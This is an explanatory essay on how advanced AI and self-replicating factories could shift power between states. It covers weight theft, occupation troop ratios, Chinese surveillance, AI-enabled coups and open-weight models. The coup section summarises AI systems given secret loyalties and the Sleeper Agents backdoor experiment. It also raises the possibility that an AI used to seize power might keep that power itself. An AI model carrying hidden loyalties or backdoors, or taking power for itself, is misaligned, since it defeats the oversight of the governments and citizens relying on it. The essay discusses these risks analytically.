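### Stealing the lead

Espionage is quieter than sabotage and can shorten the lead directly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, but any estimate depends on a judgement about what Soviet scientists would have managed alone. They were very capable, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more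 powerful bomb of their own design. They also had to find uranium and build reactors, and stolen drawings could help with that work but not replace it.

Without the spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. The extra time would have been more useful than the earlier years because the United States had many more bombs by then. According to declassified figures, it had 438 by 1951.

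Kokotajlo expects fewer leaks once machines do the research, because few people will know anything worth leaking. But a spy could steal much more at once. Fuchs could pass on a description of a bomb, while someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level protects against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. A competitor might not need to break in, since it can train its own model on the answers of a model the leader sells.

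The thief would still need enough chips and people who could run and improve the model. Delaney suggests that a shortage of computing power could keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States. In manufacturing, B would still have to build the first machines. If theft cut A's lead from twelve months to six, A's output would fall from 4,096 times B's to 64 times with monthly doubling, or from twice B's to 1.4 times with yearly doubling. B would gain a great deal in either case, but with monthly doubling it would still be too far behind to compete.

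Spying also complicates the plan for mutual sabotage. Arnold notes that agents who break into a laboratory to check on its progress can also steal its secrets. Delaney says that people who favour the plan might want AI companies to stop short of the highest security level, so that rivals can see enough to feel safe and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. The weaker security would also make the models easier to steal. That is a serious drawback for the leader, which would give up part of the lead it was trying to protect for the sake of stability.

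### Fear of a lead that may not be decisive

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the bargaining example, B attacks if it thinks its chance of winning will fall to 10%, even if its real chance would have stayed at 50%.

AI makes such mistakes more likely because nobody can count it like planes or missiles. A and B might both think they are ahead. If each believed it had a 70% chance of winning the disputed territory, each would expect to gain 60 units from a war after subtracting its losses. The territory is worth 100, so no division could satisfy them both, and they could end up fighting even without a shift in power.

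Rendall and colleagues don't think preventive war is the obvious outcome. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

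Belief in a race may also help to create one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. China's public behaviour is weak evidence about what it is doing in secret. Still, if American leaders keep announcing that the winner will dominate the world, China has a reason to start racing whether or not that is true. Similarly, Gubrud thought in 1997 that no country was likely to get far enough ahead to disarm all its rivals, but expected fear of this to be the main cause of an arms race.

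## What does governing people take beyond defeating their army?

If B's sabotage and deterrence both fail, State A's machines might destroy State B's army and still leave A facing 40 million people who have not agreed to anything. What A has to do next depends on what it wants from them. To remove a threat, it can wreck B's factories, go home and return if B rebuilds. To keep B's people quiet, it has to stay, find the few who organise attacks and stop them. To collect taxes or use B's labour, it needs most people to cooperate every day, and a guard can't easily tell whether a slow machinist is resisting.

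Most earlier conquerors wanted taxes or labour. A might not, because its own machines could do the work. It might want only B's land and ore, and for B's people not to resist. Governing B would then be a smaller job, but people could still attack A's mines, power lines and depots.

### How many guards?

The usual starting point is *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan. Quinlivan argued that the size of an occupying force should depend on the country's population rather than the number of guerrillas. Most of the force guards towns and roads, protecting residents and cutting off any help they might give insurgents. His ratios of force to population count local police and soldiers as well as foreign troops.

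The next table combines his figures with two from Goode's *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (2010). The last column applies each ratio to a country of 40 million people.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Equivalent for 40 million people |
|---|---|---|
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 88,000 |
| Ordinary US police, 1993 | 2.3 | 92,000 |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 228,000 |
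| US forces in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 264,000 |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 800,000 |
| French forces in Algeria, at their peak | Nearly 60 | 2.4 million |
| Russian forces in Chechnya, 2003 | More than 150 | More than 6 million |

For comparison, the whole US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and soldiers need rest and training between tours. Quinlivan calculated that keeping more than ten soldiers per 1,000 people in a city of one million could occupy about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. He concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

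Twenty troops per 1,000 people became a rule of thumb, and in 2006 a US Army and Marine Corps manual gave it as the minimum for fighting an insurgency. Quinlivan himself had set no threshold and called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive." According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, the standard rests on questionable assumptions. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) notes that missions in Africa often succeeded with five or fewer troops per 1,000 people. Steven Goode, of the Center for Army Analysis, points out that the Germans of 1945 had lost so completely that they offered almost no resistance. He thinks the number of troops needed also depends on how violent the insurgency is and how many of the troops are local.

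The best support for the ratio comes from *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), which compared 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. It estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75% with 40. Those estimates imply a chance of only about 55% with 20 per 1,000. A would need 640,000 guards in B for a 50% chance and 1.6 million for a 75% chance.

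Even these odds are inflated, because Kneece and colleagues counted a stalemate as a success. They also measured troop density only where the fighting took place, while most researchers use the whole country. They report four losses among the campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000 people, but their breakdown of the same campaigns implies seven.

Researchers disagree about whether troop density is linked to the outcome of a counterinsurgency. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists three statistical studies that found a link and three that found none. The question is hard to settle partly because governments send more troops to wars that are going badly, which makes large forces look less useful than they are. Even winning the fighting may not be enough. France largely defeated the rebels in Algeria but then gave the country independence.

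### Iraq and Afghanistan

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Quinlivan used his ratio to estimate that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). The United States had about 150,000 there when Baghdad fell. It then dissolved the Iraqi army, which removed several hundred thousand local men who might have counted toward the total and left many of them armed and unemployed.

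| | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops per 1,000 people, October 2003 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Highest density, including local forces | About 20, in 2007 | Roughly 15 on paper, in 2011 |
| Result | Civil war, then a fragile elected government that outlasted the occupation | The government fell in August 2021 as American forces left |

The numbers fit the rule of thumb loosely. Violence in Iraq fell sharply after President Bush sent reinforcements in 2007, when the total force reached about 20 per 1,000 people. But tens of thousands of Sunni fighters, many of them former insurgents, changed sides around the same time. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared local records of violence with interviews with 70 coalition participants, and concluded that neither change would have been enough alone. The extra troops protected the men who changed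 sides, and those men knew who the remaining insurgents were. The improvement didn't last, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from a much larger government force.

The United States spent about $763 billion on fighting in Afghanistan and $145 billion on reconstruction, and lost more than 2,450 service members, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for the reconstruction. Nearly $90 billion went to an Afghan army and police force with a nominal strength of 300,000, or 7.5 per 1,000 people in a country of about 40 million. The true figure was lower because the payroll included "ghost" soldiers who existed only on paper. Kabul fell nine days after the first provincial capital did.

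SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that the United States had built an Afghan army like its own, which depended on air strikes, foreign mechanics and resupply by air. American advisers never rated the force higher than "independent with advisors". The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019, but cut them back after signing an agreement with the Taliban in 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying. Units ran short of food and ammunition, and soldiers concluded that they were on their own. Many districts negotiated their surrender, and each surrender made others more likely.

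Some of these failures are specific to human soldiers. Robots wouldn't follow their neighbours in deserting, and A's factories could keep replacing them. But SIGAR also blames corruption, a police force that did little to protect Afghans from crime, and American alliances with brutal local strongmen. Weisiger observes that a lack of military capacity wasn't what kept the United States from imposing its preferred government in either country.

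### Knowing whom to punish

Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, used foreign troops against people he wanted out of the way. SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, quotes Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours in Afghanistan between 2002 and 2013: "He claimed they were all Taliban, and we believed him." Their raids drove the victims' communities toward the insurgency.

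The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that punishing people at random removes a reason to obey, since obedience won't keep them safe, and they may be better off joining the other side. To avoid this, a ruler has to punish only opponents, which requires knowing who did what. Outsiders rarely know, so they rely on residents, who often denounce a rival or a creditor instead of an insurgent.

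Residents also inform only when they feel safe from revenge. Kalyvas therefore expected selective killing to be most common where one side was clearly stronger but not in full control. He expected less of it where the two sides were evenly matched, because informers would be too frightened to talk, and where one side had full control, because few of its opponents would be left within reach. He checked this against village records from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, covering the German occupation and civil war of 1943–44, and the killings mostly followed the pattern.

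Kalyvas's account partly favors A, because in it people cooperate with whoever controls their street, whether they like them or not. If A could keep a robot on every corner, residents might start giving A information. They would be slower to do so if they expected A to leave or B's allies to get the same machines soon.

Random violence doesn't always backfire. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that had not been shelled. Afterwards, insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to the others. A government willing to kill enough people can sometimes reduce attacks without good information, but getting the population to pay taxes takes much more.

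Technology had already helped American forces identify people in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2011, according to The New York Times, they had stored fingerprints, iris scans or photographs of about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans. Soldiers could use these records to match a man at a checkpoint to a fingerprint on a bomb, but not to learn what a man with no record intended to do or whether his accuser was lying.

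### When conquest paid

If B is only a year behind A, it would be a rich industrial country, so Afghanistan may be the wrong comparison. Such countries have often been profitable to occupy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied Germany's occupations of its neighbours in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror can profit from occupying a modern society.

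France is the clearest example of an occupier relying on local cooperation. Economic historians estimate that France handed over about a third to a half of its output each year from 1941 to 1943. Germany managed this with only about 3,000 of its own police in the occupied zone in 1942 because it could use some 100,000 French police. French officials stayed in their jobs, railway workers ran the trains, and firms accepted German orders because they would otherwise have had to close.

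Liberman found that a conqueror's ability to extract wealth from an occupied country depends on a few conditions. The country has to be wealthy enough to produce more than its people need to live and work. The conqueror has to be willing to repress, and to keep the economy running instead of stripping it. Modernity helps the conqueror, because townspeople depend on wages and rations, and a few soldiers can control the railways and telephone exchanges that any organised resistance needs. Most people don't resist, because each person who does takes a large risk for a benefit that everyone shares.

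In the Ruhr, German workers and officials refused to cooperate, and their government printed money to support them. The French expelled well over 100,000 people and ran the railways themselves. When the German government ran out of money and gave up, the mine owners agreed to deliver coal. In the occupied Soviet Union, by contrast, Germany relied on murder and starvation, faced a large partisan war, and got much less than it got from France.

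A would gain a great deal if B's government surrendered while its ministries and police still worked. An attack that destroyed the government might be quicker, but it would leave A with a situation closer to Iraq in 2003. A's need for working institutions also limits how far it can do without local help. Germany could occupy France with a small presence because the French state did most of the governing.

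The political scientist Stephen Brooks objected in 1999 that newer economies are harder to loot. A coal mine stays where it is, but a software firm's value lies in people who can leave or work badly, and many products now depend on suppliers in several countries. This matters if A wants B's engineers, but much less if A already has machines that can do their work. Liberman's cases were also short or costly to prolong. Germany held France for four years before other armies drove it out, and the Soviet Union eventually subsidised parts of its empire with cheap fuel.

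### What Chinese surveillance has achieved

China's government monitors its own population with a network of cameras and police databases, the closest existing system to the automated monitoring that Drexler imagined.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether facial recognition helps local governments in China prevent protest. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, to almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest, local authorities bought significantly more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

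Police buy the most cameras where people protest the most, which makes it hard to tell whether the cameras reduce unrest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside local government's control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than the same weather did elsewhere.

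The study doesn't directly estimate how many protests the cameras prevented. Its most precise effect size is for the industry, where companies that won a contract produced about 49% more software over the next two years. Censorship could also distort the result on protest, because a city that invests in cameras may also get better at keeping unrest out of the news. The database would then record fewer incidents even if the actual number hadn't fallen.

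Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in western China, has the most intensive surveillance system with a detailed public record. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and found that it alerted officers to people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or often left home by the back door. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked government bulletin covering one week in June 2017. That week, the central computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin calls "education and training" and criminally detained 706.

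The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government says it was running vocational training and fighting terrorism. The programme seems to have worked as a means of control, since reports of organised violence in the region almost stopped.

China's surveillance system in Xinjiang needed a huge number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in the year after a new regional party secretary arrived in August 2016, nearly four for every 1,000 residents. The authorities built thousands of small police posts and sent around a million officials to stay with families and report on them. Officers still had to visit the people on the lists that computers produced. China also already had identity cards, registered telephones and a police force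 that spoke the language. A foreign occupier would have to capture the occupied country's records intact or rebuild them.

Surveillance has been less effective at stopping protest by ordinary people elsewhere in China. In November 2022 crowds in several cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions. Police used phone data and cameras to trace many of the protesters, but within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor counted about 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45% more than a year earlier, though some of the growth may come from better counting. Most such disputes concern wages, housing and land, and these local grievances are much less dangerous to a government than a movement to replace it.

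Language models could read everything that millions of people write and summarise it for a few officials, which older surveillance systems couldn't do. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that Chinese institutions are building language models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account whose user wanted help drafting a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. The request shows interest in such a system but doesn't show that one was working.

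### From the camera to the arrest

Enforcing a rule takes a chain of steps, and machines have got much further with some than with others.

| Step | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Cameras, phones and payment systems record continuously | Install and repair them, and cover the gaps |
| Identify | Match faces, number plates and phones to records | Supply the records and check doubtful matches |
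| Judge | Flag unusual behaviour, translate and summarise | Decide what the behaviour means and what to do about it |
| Act | Issue fines, freeze accounts, block travel; in war, drones kill | Search homes, make arrests, guard prisoners, control crowds |
| Set the rules | Draft and advise | Decide what to forbid and when to make exceptions |

Governments can already control people from a distance to some extent. In June 2022 people who had lost access to their savings planned to protest in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. From their desks, a handful of officials changed the Covid health codes of 1,317 depositors to red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. The effect didn't last. Five officials were punished over the scandal, and in July about a thousand depositors gathered outside a branch of the central bank, where men in plain clothes physically broke up the protest.

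A machine that kills someone is easier to build than one that arrests them. A cheap drone can fly into a man in the street and kill him, but taking him alive means getting through a door, identifying him correctly and restraining him without injury. So with present technology, an automated occupation would be much better at killing than at governing.

That makes errors of judgement very damaging. Suppose 20,000 of B's 40 million people are active insurgents, and A's software correctly flags 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The list would contain 19,000 insurgents and almost 400,000 bystanders. If A's drones killed everyone on it, about 95% of the dead would be bystanders and, if Kalyvas is right, many survivors would probably see no point in obeying. If A investigated each case first, it would need investigators, or AI good enough to replace them.

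If A had such AI, along with robots that could do everything a police officer does, the manpower problem would almost disappear, though both are speculative. About 190,000 robots running around the clock would work as many hours as 800,000 people working 40 hours a week. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000 each, the robot bodies would cost less than $6 billion. That is under 1% of what the United States spent fighting in Afghanistan, so A could afford ten times as many.

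Even then, A would have to decide what the robots should enforce. It would have to settle, for example, who owns a house after the registry burns down and which of B's judges may keep working. AI could answer such questions too, but A's leaders would have to choose its instructions and live with the results. B's people could still refuse to do skilled work well, and A could overcome that only by watching them very closely or by no longer needing their work.

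### A government that doesn't need its citizens

The same machines would change how A's government treats its own people. Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep governments accountable. If robots do the work and the fighting, citizens lose that leverage. He compares citizens to horses, which farms and armies stopped using once engines were available, and fears that every state could become like an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public because their revenue comes from oil instead of taxes.

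A government with obedient machines would also have less reason to fear revolt. Rulers have sometimes extended the vote because they feared an uprising that their own soldiers might refuse to put down.

The evidence behind the comparison with oil is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with oil wealth tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Norway and the Gulf monarchies suggest that a sudden source of untaxed wealth mostly preserves whatever institutions a country already has. That is somewhat reassuring for citizens of democracies, but not for B's people if A governs them as a conquered population.

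A government's dependence on people does not guarantee them rights. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers more completely than most states did, yet gave them almost no say. Courts, parties, a free press and habits of obeying the law also restrain governments, and replacing people with robots wouldn't immediately remove these restraints. But they work only if people act on them. For example, a court order to release a prisoner has no effect unless the guards obey it.

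Citizens would have some time to respond. Binder expects factories to hire more human workers early in the boom, so people might have unusually strong bargaining power just before they lost it. They could demand shares in the automated companies or legal limits on automated police. But shares would protect them only while the government enforced property rights, so limits on who controls the machines would matter more. Binder says none of this is inevitable, since the same factories can make houses and hospitals.

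### Seizing power from inside

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar consider a faster route in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Those most likely to attempt this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI. The argument is about future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

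At present, even a dictator needs soldiers to fire and civil servants to process orders, and either can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, and justify this as modernisation. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that an army or ministry adopts systems that will later obey someone else. Or a few people could gain a technological lead over everyone else in their country by keeping the most capable AI to themselves, then use that AI to plan a takeover and find weaknesses in the country's defences.

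Experiments lend some support to the idea of secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, though it is much simpler to hide than a plan to help someone seize power. A year later, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Most governments buying AI from a company would also lack that access.

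A small group plotting a coup with AI would gain little if the police, the courts and competing companies all had systems almost as good. The group would need a large capability lead over the rest of the country, which rapid progress would make more likely. It would also need armed force. Until machines control most of the military's weapons, plotters would have to persuade soldiers to join them, though they may not need many. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

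Governments can also take fairly simple precautions. They could require military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, let outside experts inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, buy from several companies, and give more than one institution access to the best models. A head of state planning a coup would be in a good position to block these measures, so they would have to be in place before the systems are deployed.

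A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI's aims differed from theirs, it could keep the power it had taken. That risk might deter cautious plotters, but not reckless ones.

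## What happens to the balance when designs are openly shared?

Publishing powerful designs could make a coup in State A harder and protect State B from coercion. But it would also help groups that both states want to keep weak, and it might leave the strongest states as far ahead as before. These effects depend largely on what people can do with a design once they have it.

Anyone who wants to copy a machine needs the design, the know-how to carry it out, materials and energy, and a first machine to start from. Publication supplies the design and sometimes part of the know-how. If any of the rest is scarce, whoever controls it still decides who can make copies.

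| | Design | Know-how | Materials and energy | First machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | General principles are public | Takes years to acquire | Fissile material is scarce and guarded | Plants to produce the material are hard to buy or hide |
| 3D-printed guns | Free online | Modest | Ammunition is scarce where governments control it | Printers are cheap |
| Open-weight AI models | Weights are free, but most of the training recipe is private | Needed to run a model reliably | Advanced chips are scarce | The downloaded model |
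| Self-replicating machines (hypothetical) | Scarce until it leaks | Mostly in the machine's software | Ore, energy and any parts the machine can't make | Scarce until one copy escapes |

### Bombs, printed guns and AI models

For decades, outsiders have been able to work out the basic design of an atomic bomb. Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran in the 1960s. The laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded within about three years, but they did not have to build the bomb.

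Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, as building a stealth fighter does. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), two Edinburgh sociologists argued that if the designers all retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. British scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it, as the two authors recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

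Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds the case of Pakistan. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but he thinks this hardly sped up its programme. His other example is Livermore, whose designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge when the laboratory opened in 1952, yet their first two tests failed. This is weaker evidence about copying, because they were testing new kinds of weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

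Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, has been a bigger obstacle. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi call control over this material the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons so far. They also concede that engineers can learn relevant skills from civilian reactors, and that there might be a simpler way to build a crude weapon.

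The design was the main thing people lacked to print a gun. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed put the files for a plastic pistol online. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department made the group take them down, and other sites kept copies. Printers and plastic are cheap, but a printed gun still needs ammunition, which many countries control strictly. In Myanmar, opponents of the army that seized power in 2021 printed some of their first guns and reportedly turned to captured or bought weapons when they could get them. They could not print aircraft or artillery, which the army still had.

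Open-weight AI models are easier to copy than either, because the download is the finished product. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

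The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a different method. For each open model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that had already matched it by the open model's release day. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind. But release dates leave out the time a company spends using a new model internally, so the real lag may be longer.

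Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, for instance, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

The four-month lag also applies only to those with plenty of chips. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

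Know-how matters too. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 51% of those who used open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes most of the difference to poor tools and lack of trust. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) also reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with a complete account of its training data. A follower that downloads a model can therefore run and adapt it without knowing how to make a better one. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing, the follower would keep its last download but fall behind.

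### Once one machine escapes

A self-replicating machine would produce more of itself, whereas sharing a gun design or downloading a model doesn't produce the printers or chips needed to use it. Once a working copy of the machine and its design had left A's control, the machine would no longer be scarce for anyone able to supply its inputs.

If a factory could run without skilled workers, much of the know-how would travel with its design. Dennis describes a similar change with the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does the work. In the same way, much of the skill needed to run the factory would be built into its machines before anyone could steal the design.

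The new owner would still need time, materials, energy and any parts the machine couldn't make. Going from one machine to a million takes 20 doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes a month and 20 years if each takes a year. If the machine had 99% closure and the missing part were a chip, someone with a stolen copy couldn't finish a second machine without buying chips.

Suppose state A has a two-year lead, starts with 1,000 machines and publishes the design the same day. State B has three times A's industrial base, so after six months of retooling it starts with 3,000 machines. State C has almost no industry, but after the same six months it gets a single machine and lets it copy itself. If A had kept the design secret, B would still have started with 3,000 machines, but only after two years.

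| Doubling time | A's capacity compared with B's, design secret | A's compared with B's, design published | A's compared with C's, design published | Time C needs to grow from one machine to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times | 0.5 times | 1,400 times | 11.6 years |
| Three months | 85 times | 1.3 times | 4,000 times | 2.9 years |
| One month | 5.6 million times | 21 times | 64,000 times | 11.6 months |

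With yearly doubling, publication costs A first place. If A waited a year before publishing, it would end up roughly level with B. With monthly doubling, A would remain far ahead even after publishing at once, because B's six months of retooling would cost it six doublings. (As before, the millions ignore shortages of ore and energy.)

In this example, openness brings B much closer to A, or even past it, but C gains almost nothing on B. B and C grow at the same rate, so B has 3,000 times C's capacity whatever the doubling time. This fits the claim that openness favours whoever already has the most industry better than it fits the view, which people sometimes hold, that openness makes states more equal, at least while nothing limits growth.

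Once B ran out of room to grow, C could reach the same size 11.6 doublings later, provided it had as much land, ore and energy. A large sunny country with little industry today might then overtake a small industrial one. With monthly doubling, C would have to wait less than a year, but with yearly doubling it would have to survive more than a decade next to a much stronger neighbour, which could use that time to buy or seize C's mines.

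### More weapons on both sides

But C may not need to match B if its new factories make it hard to invade. Published designs would let every state make more weapons, which could change who wins even if the ratio between two states' weapons stayed the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens as both attacker and defender invest more. In their model of an invasion, a border has ten points where an attack might come, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates, but it loses two soldiers for each defender it has to overcome. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there and gets 0.8 of a unit through. Their formula gives these results for equal forces:

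| Units on each side | Units that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

As both sides get more weapons, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit more gaps in the defence, but the advantage later shifts to the defender as those gaps are filled. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to the German invasion of France in 1940, which went around the fortified Maginot Line. Cost was a significant reason France hadn't extended the line, so the defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

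C's prospects look better in the model than in the growth figures. A defender with five units stops an attacker of any size, since the attacker can't bring more than one unit to bear at any point. C would therefore need only enough drones to cover its border, however many B had. But the model has only one round of fighting. With self-replicating factories, B could replace its losses and attack again until C ran out. Before it had enough drones, C would also have to pass through the middle range of the table, where extra weapons on both sides make invasion easier.

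Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. If each finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that this depends on defenders actually making the investment. A hospital that never updates its computers gets no protection from better tools for finding flaws.

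Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may apply to drone swarms but probably not to missile defence. Biology may also favour attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI model may not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity. Wider access to drone designs might therefore make states safer in the long run, but everyone would be less safe if more people had access to dangerous biology.

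### Small groups

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons but worries that it could widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, but a sect that hides or wants to die is much harder to threaten.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum article, distinguishes weapons limited mostly by expertise, such as biological weapons, from those limited by physical inputs, such as nuclear weapons. Even perfect advice wouldn't give a group enriched uranium. The article's main case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed because its members didn't understand what they were working with, and AI could supply that kind of understanding.

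How much this would help is uncertain. If tacit knowledge matters in biology as it does in nuclear weapons, written advice can replace only part of what a group lacks. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions the related argument that biological and nuclear weapons face far higher practical barriers than attacks on software do. But a small chance of success can still be dangerous when many people may try. As an invented example, suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, and that open designs gave each of them a 1% chance of making one in a given year. A country of 40 million would have 40 such people, and the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 33% a year.

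Mike Treder, who wrote the essay about the conquistadors and nanotechnology, goes further in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2005). He foresees repeated coups, civil wars and nations breaking up into hostile and immensely powerful tribes. This could happen only if molecular factories helped rebels more than they helped the government. But a group with one factory would face a state with millions of them, as well as police and a large territory for its factories.

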